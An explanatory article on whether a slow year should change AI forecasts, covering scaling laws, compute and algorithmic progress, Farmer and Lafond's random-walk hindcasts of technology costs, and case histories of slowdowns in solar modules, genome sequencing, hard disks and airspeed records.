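# Long-run trendlines in AI forecasting and the weight of one slow year

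## What is a technological trendline, and what can "slowing returns" mean?

A technological trendline is a curve that forecasters fit to past measurements of a technology and extend to predict later ones. It can track inputs, such as the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train an AI model, or outputs, such as models' test scores. Several of these quantities have grown at a fairly steady pace for years, which lets forecasters estimate when each will reach a given level.

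*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses trend extrapolation alongside three other forecasting methods: expert surveys, prediction markets, and causal models that derive a date from assumptions about compute and research. Surveys draw on people who know the field, but their answers vary with the wording of the question. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median for "high-level machine intelligence". Builders of causal models have to state their assumptions, and modest changes to those assumptions can shift the forecast by decades. Extrapolation starts from data that anyone can check, but it assumes the trend will continue, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

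A slow year is any year whose measured gain falls clearly below the average of the record before it, whatever the cause. Someone who has drawn a trendline through several good years must then decide whether to keep, adjust or discard it, usually before anyone knows why the year was slow. Identifying what slowed helps with that decision.

### Straight lines and the ways they bend

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is then constant. Here is a quantity with a doubling time of one year:

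| Year | Quantity | Gain over the year before | Doublings since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 6 |

On an ordinary chart, the last two years make everything before them look small. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 32 to 64, and the points fall on a straight line. A quantity that starts at x₀ and doubles every T years equals x₀ · 2^(t/T) after t years. Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ x₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T.

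Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks data on the field, gives the growth rate of training compute for frontier language models in three equivalent forms: 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year.

Now suppose that the series in the table gains only half a doubling in year 3. What happened depends on what comes next. These columns count doublings since year 0:

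| Year | Trend holds | Bump | Trend break | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

A bump is a temporary departure from a trend, after which the old growth rate returns. In this example the series stays half a year behind its old trendline, but in other cases it catches up. A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate, upward or downward. A plateau is a lasting fall in the growth rate to near zero. The three slow series are identical in year 3, but by year 6 the quantity is about 45 after the bump, 16 after the break and less than 6 on the plateau, compared with 64 on the old trendline.

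An S-curve, or sigmoid, slows more gently. It rises almost exponentially, passes an inflection point and levels off under a ceiling. In its standard (logistic) form, the proportional growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling and r the starting rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of its starting value, and at the inflection point, halfway up, it is 50%. The early part of an S-curve therefore looks very much like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes it hard to distinguish from an exponential using early data alone.

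### Three curves that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether AI is slowing tend to run three graphs together.

The input curve plots compute over time. According to Epoch AI's figures, the compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, because developers have used more and better chips and longer training runs.

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of training data or the compute used to train it. The slope gives the returns from scaling, which are how much a model improves when its developer multiplies those inputs. The law does not include time, so it can hold even through a year in which nobody trains a model.

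Forecasting charts usually plot a measure of AI performance against calendar time. One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks (standardised tests). The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Another measure is the time horizon, introduced by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

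A rough identity connects the three:

*yearly progress ≈ (returns from inputs × yearly growth of inputs) + progress in algorithms*

Growth here means an increase in the logarithm, so a fivefold increase counts the same whether the starting value is small or large. "Algorithms" means everything that lets a developer get more out of the same compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) quantify these terms in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They place models on one capability scale, using the method that also underlies the Epoch index, and then express capability as k · ln(compute) + b. The slope k is the return from compute. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation by the same recipe. The intercept b captures the quality of the algorithms, and it rose by about 0.30 a year among frontier models.

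With compute growing fivefold a year, Epoch AI's figure, the compute term is 0.27 units a year (the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61). Adding 0.30 for algorithms gives 0.57. Ho and colleagues measured a frontier trend of 0.55 units a year, and 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

That match is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm term is calculated by subtracting compute's share from each model's capability. The two parts therefore have to add up to roughly the right total. The split between them is much less certain. Estimates of k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the Llama generations, and algorithms could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Ho and colleagues also assume that better algorithms raise b without changing k, but they lacked the data to test this.

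### A scaling law worked through

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gave the first systematic account of how language models improve with scale. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When developers divide compute sensibly between model size and data, loss falls as compute increases, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050. The pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening at the upper end, though they noted that it must eventually flatten before loss reaches zero.

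Later work usually adds a floor. The general form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states it, is L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α). Here L∞ is error that no amount of compute removes, and the rest is reducible. Suppose that reducible error starts at 100 and α is 0.05. Ten to the power −0.05 is 0.891, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of what remains:

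| Compute | Reducible error left | Removed by this step | Removed per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 10 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 79.4 | 9.7 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 | 8.6 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000 | 63.1 | 7.7 | 0.00085 |

Returns per unit of compute fall sharply from the first row onward, though the law never changes. The 2020 formula already included diminishing returns in this sense, so someone who notices them in a later year learns nothing new about that year.

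Progress stays steady over time because compute multiplies each year. Fivefold annual growth in compute removes 7.7% of the remaining error each year and halves it in a little under nine years. If developers instead added the same amount of compute each year, going from 1 unit to 2, 3 and 4, the yearly cuts would be 3.4%, then 2.0%, then 1.4%. Progress on the forecasting chart would slow even though the scaling law still held.

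Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) emphasizes this contrast. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. Each 70-fold increase would reduce the loss by only about 19%, but users could easily see the difference each time. The essay concludes that AI progress is impressive over time but unimpressive relative to the resources used. That seems right, and it means two people can look at the same record and disagree about whether scaling "works".

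Applying the 0.05 exponent to reducible error alone is a simplification, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted total loss with no floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares a Kaplan exponent of 0.057 with 0.155 to 0.178 from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study whose formula has a floor. With the Chinchilla values, a tenfold increase in compute removes 30 to 34% of reducible error, and halving that error takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute, compared with about a million times at an exponent of 0.05.

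Researchers have not fully settled how much of that gap comes from the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), however, finds exponents of roughly 1/20, and similar values when it adds a floor. The table's argument holds either way, because any positive exponent gives diminishing returns per unit of compute. But a floor can make a chart of total loss misleading. On logarithmic axes, total loss levels off towards L∞ while reducible error keeps falling along a straight line, so returns can seem to be giving out when α has not changed.

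### One slow year, several possible causes

On the capability scale, compute contributes 0.27 units a year and algorithms 0.30, for a total of 0.57. If next year's gain is 0.43, about a quarter less, the returns from compute may have halved, from 0.168 to 0.084. Alternatively, the returns may be unchanged while compute grew 2.2-fold instead of fivefold, which halves its logarithmic growth. Or the returns and compute growth may both have held steady while the contribution from algorithms fell to 0.16. The forecasting chart would look the same in all three cases, and people would describe any of them as "slowing returns".

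Strictly speaking, only the halved slope counts as slowing returns, and it has the worst implications for a forecast. Every later multiplication of compute would also yield less, so a developer could not get back to the old line just by restoring the old growth in spending. Researchers can look for this directly by comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did so with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of time horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, with some levelling off at the top. A straight line fitted better once they adjusted for some models having been trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. They call the evidence limited, and it comes from only two model families.

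Slower growth of inputs doesn't change the scaling curve. The forecast then depends on whether compute growth recovers, which is a matter of budgets, chips and power and can't be read from a performance chart. How much a compute slowdown reduces progress is disputed. In the calculation above, halving compute growth cuts yearly progress by a quarter because algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress also depends on compute, since researchers need it for experiments. In their model, halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizon. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out AI systems speeding up research through better software alone, so their result is less credible to a reader who thinks that likely.

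A slower yearly gain with no known cause is weaker evidence than either, partly because the slowdown may come from the way progress is measured. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as a sigmoid of capability. Equal steps in capability can then raise a score from 12% to 50%, then to 88%, then only to 98%. The last step looks like a slowdown only because the test has few hard questions left.

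Choice of unit can do the same thing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, each of which a model gets right with probability p. The number of steps it can complete without error half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p):

| Accuracy on a single step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 95% | about 14 |
| 97.5% | about 27 |
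| 98.75% | about 55 |

Accuracy gains shrink from 5 points to 2.5 to 1.25, while the length of task doubles each time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. The exact doublings are an idealisation, because many models in Sinha and colleagues' experiments made more mistakes after reading their earlier ones, so their errors were not independent. Still, looking at the same models, one forecaster could report a slow year based on short-question accuracy while another reports a normal one based on task length.

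According to Epoch AI's current figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the capabilities index has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. On these figures, "AI is slowing" is true of growth in chip sales, but it doesn't follow that returns from scaling are slowing, because none of the three series measures them.

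## How well have long-run trends predicted other technologies?

METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019, so it is too short to show how often a trend of this kind holds up. Many other technologies have longer records, which researchers can use for hindcasts. A hindcast is a forecast made from only the data available at a past date and scored against what happened later.

Albright (2002) scored a set of technology forecasts from 1967. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in all other fields. Albright attributes this to the sustained trends of rising capabilities and falling costs that computing already had in 1967, which forecasters could extend. This hit rate doesn't measure how large the misses were or how quickly they grow as a forecast reaches further ahead. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and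 Lafond, 2015) calculated both for a large collection of cost records.

### Fifty-three falling costs

Farmer and Lafond began with yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, most of them from a Santa Fe Institute database. They kept the 53 whose costs fell by a statistically significant amount over the full record. These include transistors, beer and wind turbines, but 39 are industrial chemicals or metals. Many series have only 15 or 20 yearly points. The shortest, for the sweetener sorbitol, has 8, and the longest, for milk in the United States, has 79.

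A few of them show the range. The yearly shock in the last column is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around their average, in units of the natural logarithm of cost:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in log cost | Equivalent yearly fall | Yearly shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 39% | 0.24 |
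| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 10% | 0.15 |
| PVC plastic | 23 | −0.07 | 7% | 0.06 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 2% | 0.02 |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less evenly. A straight line relating the size of the shocks to the pace of improvement accounts for 87% of the variation across the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this. For solar modules, the typical shock is larger than the average gain. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, prices would rise in roughly one year out of four even if the underlying trend stayed the same.

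### Shocks that stay

Write y for the natural logarithm of cost. The usual way to fit a trendline is a regression on time:

*y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)*

Here μ is the slope and e(t) is that year's error. Each error is independent of the last, so after a bad year the series should jump back to the line.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

*y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)*

The drift μ is the average yearly change (negative when costs fall), and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the whole future path by the amount of the shock, and the trend then continues at the old rate from the new level. The earlier table of doublings shows this as the bump that leaves the series permanently half a year behind.

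The choice of model matters after a disappointing year. A forecaster using regression expects progress to return to the old trendline, while one using a random walk starts from the latest point and adds μ for each year ahead. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. They acknowledge that most of their series are too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models, so the case for the random walk rests mainly on its forecasting record.

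They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. That average equals the total change over the period divided by m, so only the first and last points affect it.

### Luck and ignorance

A forecast τ years ahead can miss for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year and accumulate, which contributes a variance of K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the slope from m noisy yearly changes, so the estimate itself has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in the slope repeats each year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

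*variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)*

The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and more past data would not reduce it. The second reflects uncertainty about the slope, which shrinks as the record gets longer. For a forecast five years ahead based on ten past yearly changes, the terms are 5 and 2.5, so the standard error is √7.5, or about 2.7 times a typical yearly shock. With only five past changes, both terms are 5, and the standard error rises to √10, or about 3.2 times a typical yearly shock.

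Suppose a forecaster had six years of solar prices with the drift and shock shown above. The five-year forecast would be a fall of about 39%, with a standard error of 3.2 shocks of 0.15, which is 0.47 on the log scale, or a factor of 1.6 either way. If the price came in one standard error above the forecast, it would end up almost where it started. The trendline is still informative, but six years of data don't determine it very precisely.

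In practice, K is also unknown. Estimating it from the same m changes multiplies the expected squared error, measured in estimated shocks, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is about 1.3 for ten changes and 2 for five. It also replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, whose fatter tails make large misses more likely.

The simple formula assumes that shocks are independent, and the cost data suggest otherwise. Bad years tended to follow bad years. Part of this may come from the way statisticians record prices, because averaging a random walk over each year makes neighbouring changes correlated. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock spill over into the following year:

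*y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)*

Here v is an independent yearly disturbance and θ is the share of it that recurs a year later. The forecaster makes the same forecast as before, but the variance of the error becomes

*K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]*

Setting θ to zero gives back the simple formula. The value that best matched the observed errors was 0.63, and the last column uses it:

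| Years ahead (τ) | Past changes (m) | Luck (τ) | Slope (τ²/m) | Standard error in yearly shocks, θ = 0 | Standard error in yearly shocks, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5.5 | 7.1 |

### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula from every possible starting year in every series. Each time, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast every later year on record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 made for 20 years ahead or less.

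They then divided each error by that technology's estimated shock and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that horizon. If the model is right, the scaled errors should all follow a single Student distribution, whether they come from a one-year forecast for milk or a fifteen-year forecast for memory chips. With θ at 0.63, the errors fit that distribution closely enough that the test could not reject the model. The version with independent shocks failed badly because it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

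That result deserves somewhat less weight because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the errors. When they measured θ directly in each series, the average was only about 0.25, and the test rejected the model at that value. The higher value probably reflects something else, such as slopes that drift over time. It seems safer to treat it as an allowance for the model's faults than as a measure of how shocks persist. Still, a single value matched the errors at twenty different horizons, which fitting it did not guarantee.

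The forecasts are also less varied than one would expect from their number. The number of forecasts from a series grows roughly with the square of its length, so US milk alone supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts and about a fifth of those actually used. Farmer and Lafond found that the results are qualitatively the same when every technology gets equal weight.

Two of their other results bear on how to treat a slow year. Forecasts improved steadily as the estimation window grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as much as they would if the underlying slopes were constant. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test longer windows. This suggests that a forecaster who dismissed older data as stale and fit only the most recent years would have done worse. At long horizons, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but this bias was not statistically significant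 up to 11 years ahead, and few series extend much further.

Some of the 53 technologies had clear trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, but their results include the forecast errors the breaks caused. They claim that breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts on average. That finding does not explain why particular technologies stalled or show whether they recovered.

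Using 33 yearly changes in solar module costs up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same inputs would have given about 1% if they had assumed that each year's shock was independent. The central forecast is the same in both cases, so θ, which sets the correlation between shocks, affects only how surprised a forecaster should be by a bad outcome.

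### Does it help to know what drives the trend?

The passage of time doesn't itself lower costs, so a forecaster might hope to do better by using something that does. The oldest candidate is cumulative production, the total quantity of a product that manufacturers have ever made. In an experience curve, which goes back to Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the product's cost by a constant fraction. On logarithmic scales the curve is a straight line with slope ω. For solar modules ω is −0.38, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), a cut of 23%.

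In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of hindcasts on 51 of the 53 technologies. They gave the experience curve the actual future production figures, a large advantage that no real forecaster would have, but it still did only slightly better than extending the past cost trend over time. The two methods mostly missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

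An identity that Sahal pointed out in 1979 explains why. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and log cost changes at a steady rate μ, then ω must equal μ/r. For solar, μ was −0.121 a year and r was 0.318, which gives an ω of −0.38. This works even if yearly production is somewhat uneven, because a running total evens out the good and bad years. For PVC, yearly growth had a standard deviation of 0.136 for production but 0.024 for cumulative production. When cumulative production grows that steadily, plotting cost against it gives much the same line as plotting cost against the date.

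The two methods would give different forecasts if production growth changed. Halving that growth would halve the rate of progress predicted by an experience curve but wouldn't affect a time trend. A record in which production always grew steadily can't show which forecast is right. Lafond and colleagues show that, if the experience curve holds, forecasters can estimate the curve's slope better when past production growth has fluctuated more. They also warn that the causation may run the other way, since cheaper products sell more. Earlier evidence is mixed. Alberth found in 2008 that experience curves were far better than time trends, while Funk and Magee found in 2015 that technologies could improve a lot with little production.

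AI forecasters have the same problem with compute. It has grown so steadily that a chart of performance against compute looks much like a chart of performance against time. This steadiness makes the trendline attractive, but it also makes it hard to tell what would happen if spending slowed, which is partly why that question is still disputed.

Adding variables hasn't reliably improved forecasts either. Farmer and Lafond expected that data on production, patents and research spending would make forecasts considerably better. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests a related idea by predicting whether the frontier of a technological capability will advance in a given year. It compares a model that uses four measures of the frontier's own history with one that adds twenty indicators of the products on the market. In most of the 19 test years from 2005 to 2023, the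 larger model was worse at ranking which capabilities would advance. Advances to which it gave a high probability also happened less often than it predicted. Predicting whether a frontier will move this year is different from predicting how far it will move in ten, but the result is a reason to be wary of an elaborate model that beats a plain trendline only on past data.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on such performance curves at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking and sets out a research agenda. Lafond helped to lead that work, so the review doesn't count as outside confirmation.

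Some newer work concerns adoption, which behaves differently from cost. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their use grew along S-curves of remarkably similar shape. Forecasts can still be wide, and the paper's 90% interval for solar electricity in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range. The findings also don't show that performance will level off when adoption does, because a technology can keep getting cheaper or better after its use stops growing.

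### How much of this carries over to AI?

The short AI record is less of an obstacle than it seems, because each of Farmer and Lafond's main hindcasts used only six years of data, and METR's time-horizon series now covers about seven. With seven yearly changes, the simple formula gives a five-year forecast a standard error of 2.9 shocks, which is between the two cases worked above.

If progress is a random walk, the uncertainty of the slope depends on how many years the data cover, so having dozens of models in the series doesn't reduce it. Monthly data contain twelve times as many changes as yearly data, but each change is a correspondingly less precise measure of the yearly slope, so the slope estimate doesn't improve. The extra points do help a forecaster estimate the size of the shocks. That estimate has to come from AI data, because no technology in the collection improved as fast. A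 time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year.

A more serious problem is that AI capability has no natural unit, whereas halving the price of a watt of solar capacity means the same thing at $10 as at $1. Cost data have flaws too. The price of a television, for example, doesn't reflect how much better televisions became over the course of the record. Farmer and Lafond argue that such flaws only add noise, so cleaner data would make the forecasts look better. That argument is weaker for AI capability, because the error formula assumes that yearly gains have the same average and spread throughout the record, and whether they do depends on the scale. The cost studies show that the logarithm of cost is a good scale for costs, but not whether index points or the logarithm of task length is the right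 scale for AI.

 

The selection of technologies also limits what we can learn about plateaus from these records. Researchers tend to keep long records of technologies that succeeded, and Farmer and Lafond chose their series mainly because the data were available. They then dropped 13 of the 66 for showing no significant improvement over the whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. That cut relies on hindsight, because a forecaster halfway through one of these records couldn't have known which group it would end up in. It also removes technologies whose early gains later faded or reversed. Farmer and Lafond found that their results hold when they discard a random half of the remaining 53, but that check can't detect the bias, because every half is drawn from technologies already selected for having improved.

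The chemical series have a related weakness. Many come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they omit any later stall in those products. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their nearly identical dataset probably has a strong sample bias. When applied to AI, the published error bars are probably too narrow on the side of slower progress because of this bias. People are forecasting AI because it has recently improved so fast, and some technologies chosen for that reason will have improved that fast partly by luck.

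INET Oxford, the institute behind most of this research, has a programme that will study the diffusion and performance of AI. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) already provides one direct test on AI data. It compares ways of predicting benchmark performance from earlier results only. Methods that took account of timing did much better than an average of all past scores. On monthly data, all five methods that modelled the trajectory, including plain linear extrapolation, also beat a forecast based on the latest observation alone. This supports using the trend, but the test covers only forecasts one period ahead, where uncertainty about the slope hardly matters. In the table above, with ten past changes, that uncertainty adds a tenth as much variance as luck one step ahead, and as much as luck ten steps ahead.

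## When other technologies slowed, which recovered and which did not?

Individual histories can show how particular slowdowns ended. The five below have dated records, and they turned out very differently.

| Series | Before | Slow stretch | Afterwards | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US price of solar modules | −3.5% a year, 1989–2004 | +3.9% a year, 2004–2008 | −26% a year, 2008–2013 | Silicon shortage |
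| Cost of sequencing a human genome | −82% a year, Oct 2007–Oct 2011 | −16% a year, Oct 2011–Apr 2015 | −68% in one quarter, then −13% a year to May 2022 | Wait for the next generation of machines |
| Hard-disk density (first slowdown) | +50% a year to 1971 | About +25% a year for 20 years | +60% a year | Maturing methods |
| Hard-disk density (second slowdown) | +60% a year at its fastest | +14% a year over eight years from the late 2000s | Still slowing when the record ends | Physical limit |
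| Airspeed record | +129 mph a year, 1956–1965 | +11 mph a year, 1965–1976 | No new record since | Probably lack of demand |

### Solar modules and the silicon shortage

US companies sold solar modules for an average of $2.99 per watt of capacity in 2004, according to the US Energy Information Administration's table *Photovoltaic Cell and Module Shipments by Type, Trade, and Prices, 1982-2009*. The price was $3.50 in 2006 and still $3.49 in 2008, with no adjustment for inflation. The rate of decline before the rise depends on the starting year. Prices fell 3.5% a year from 1989 to 2004, but 5.4% a year if measured from their peak in 1991.

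The cause was a shortage of very pure silicon, the main component of most solar cells. As The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) explained, Germany greatly increased its solar subsidies in 2004, and silicon producers didn't keep up with the resulting demand. The price of silicon rose from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008.

An observer could have worked this out after one bad year. ACHR News' *Report Shows Rapid Growth in Solar Manufacturing in 2005* (October 2006) described rising demand, silicon supply disruptions and rising costs. Shipments fit that account, because when sales grow while the price rises, the likely problem is too little supply. Companies shipped 25% more capacity in 2005 than in 2004, and more than five times as much by 2008.

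The length of the shortage was harder to predict. An analyst looking ahead to 2008 told Greentech Media that the worst was over, and The Economist expected silicon to get cheaper soon. Both were right. The average module price fell from $1.96 in 2010 to $0.75 in 2013, according to EIA's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2006–22*. The 2010 price was already below the old trendline, whether the line starts in 1989 or 1991. Silicon cost $6.88 a kilogram in December 2025, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend*.

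A random walk fitted to the prices from 1989 to 2008 gives about $3.15 for 2013, four times the real price, because every shock in a random walk is permanent. The old trendline gives roughly $1.80 to $2.20, which is still far too high. The random walk may be the better default across many technologies, but a forecaster who knows that new factories can end a shortage has reason to expect the shock to reverse.

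Part of the later fall was temporary too. Pillai (2015), in *Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics*, studied 15 manufacturers from 2005 to 2012 and attributed their falling costs to cheaper silicon, the growing share of Chinese producers, technical improvements and investment across the industry. Average gross margins fell from 22% in 2010 to 2% in 2012, so prices fell faster than costs. *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* warned that mechanically extrapolating recent prices would be misleading if excess factory capacity had caused the steep decline. From 2013 to 2021, prices fell by about 9% a year, roughly a third of the rate in the previous five years.

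### Sequencing between generations of machines

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracks how much the sequencing centres it funds spend per genome, and *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, reproduces the record. A genome cost about $7.1 million in October 2007 and $7,743 four years later. The centres had switched to a second generation of sequencing machines, which first appear in the data in January 2008. Progress then slowed sharply. A genome still cost $4,211 in April 2015, but would have cost about $20 if the earlier rate had continued.

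In the May 2013 commentary *After the gold rush*, Hall (2013) pointed out that the cost of genome sequencing had risen 12% between April and October 2012. Hall acknowledged that it had since fallen again, but told readers to forget Moore's law, NHGRI's yardstick for progress, under which the cost would halve every two years. Hall wrote that funders would have to expect more expensive experiments and researchers should stop promising cheap genomes.

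Two months later, the blog Core Genomics (2013) replied that the cost had gone up because Illumina, a maker of sequencing machines, had raised its prices. The blog's author thought the real price was still falling. An observer could distinguish a supplier's price rise from a physical limit within a year, but couldn't tell from the cause when a better machine would arrive.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell from $4,211 to $1,363 in the single quarter to July 2015. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) attributes this drop to Illumina's X Ten system. On a logarithmic scale, that quarter accounted for 42% of the progress between October 2011 and May 2022, when the cost reached $525. A forecaster looking at almost any other year of that decade would have seen slow progress.

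Hall was wrong about cheap genomes but partly right about the pace. From October 2012 to May 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome fell 23% a year, compared with 29% under Moore's law. It had fallen 35% a year even before the second-generation machines. The enormous savings from those machines lasted, but the cost has since fallen more slowly than in either earlier period, so this was a trend break rather than a bump or a plateau. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina claimed a cost of $200 as of 2024, but the manufacturer's figure may not count the same expenses as the official series.

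### Hard disks slowed twice

The density of a hard disk is the number of bits that fit on a square inch of its surface. Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in.* puts it at 2,000 for IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, and 780,000 by 1971, growth of about 50% a year. Growth slowed to around 25% a year for the next 20 years as the underlying technologies matured. Magnetoresistive read-heads, which detect magnetic fields through changes in electrical resistance, then combined with better disks and interfaces to raise growth to 60% a year.

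That counts as a recovery, but a very late one. After 20 years of 25% annual growth, density was about one thirty-eighth of what 50% growth would have produced. Growing at 60% a year, it would take more than 50 years to return to the old trendline. A forecaster who expected growth to recover would have been right about the rate but badly wrong about the level for decades.

People came to rely on the fast growth that followed. The Register (2014) quotes Rosenthal, who writes about long-term data storage, on the common belief that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever, because storage would soon cost almost nothing. Rosenthal argued that by then this belief was no longer true.

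Engineers in the industry already knew why density growth was slowing. In *Future Storage Landscape*, a September 2012 IBM presentation, Fontana (2012) said that growth was falling to about 20% a year for both disks and flash memory, mainly because of limits on the size of the cells that hold each bit. Manufacturers can only print features so small, and heat disturbs magnetic regions that are too small. The analysis firm IHS similarly forecast growth of 19% a year from 2011 to 2016, according to eWeek's *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density*.

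Two years after Fontana's presentation, an industry consortium was more hopeful. Its roadmap, described in AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014), projected 30% annual growth and 100-terabyte drives by 2025 as new recording methods entered the mainstream. Growth instead averaged 14% a year over eight years and was still slowing, according to *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn. Seagate now claims a little over 4 terabytes per disk, so a 100-terabyte drive would need about 25 disks.

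In this case, someone who asked an engineer after a slow year could have learned that the cause was physical, but even the engineer's forecast turned out too high. Laboratories had demonstrated new methods that promised ten times the density, but the roadmap expected them to reach the market too soon. Such hopes were reasonable given the recovery of the 1990s, but that recovery had also taken 20 years to come.

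### The airspeed record stops

Airspeed is the only one of these series to have stopped. *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, part of an AI Impacts study of sudden jumps in technology, calculates that records rose by an average of 16 mph a year until just before 1956. In 1956, Britain's Fairey Delta 2 jet raised the record by the equivalent of 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, and records rose by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The last record, set in July 1976, was 2,193 mph, only 123 mph above the 1965 record. AI Impacts took the data from Wikipedia and did not verify them.

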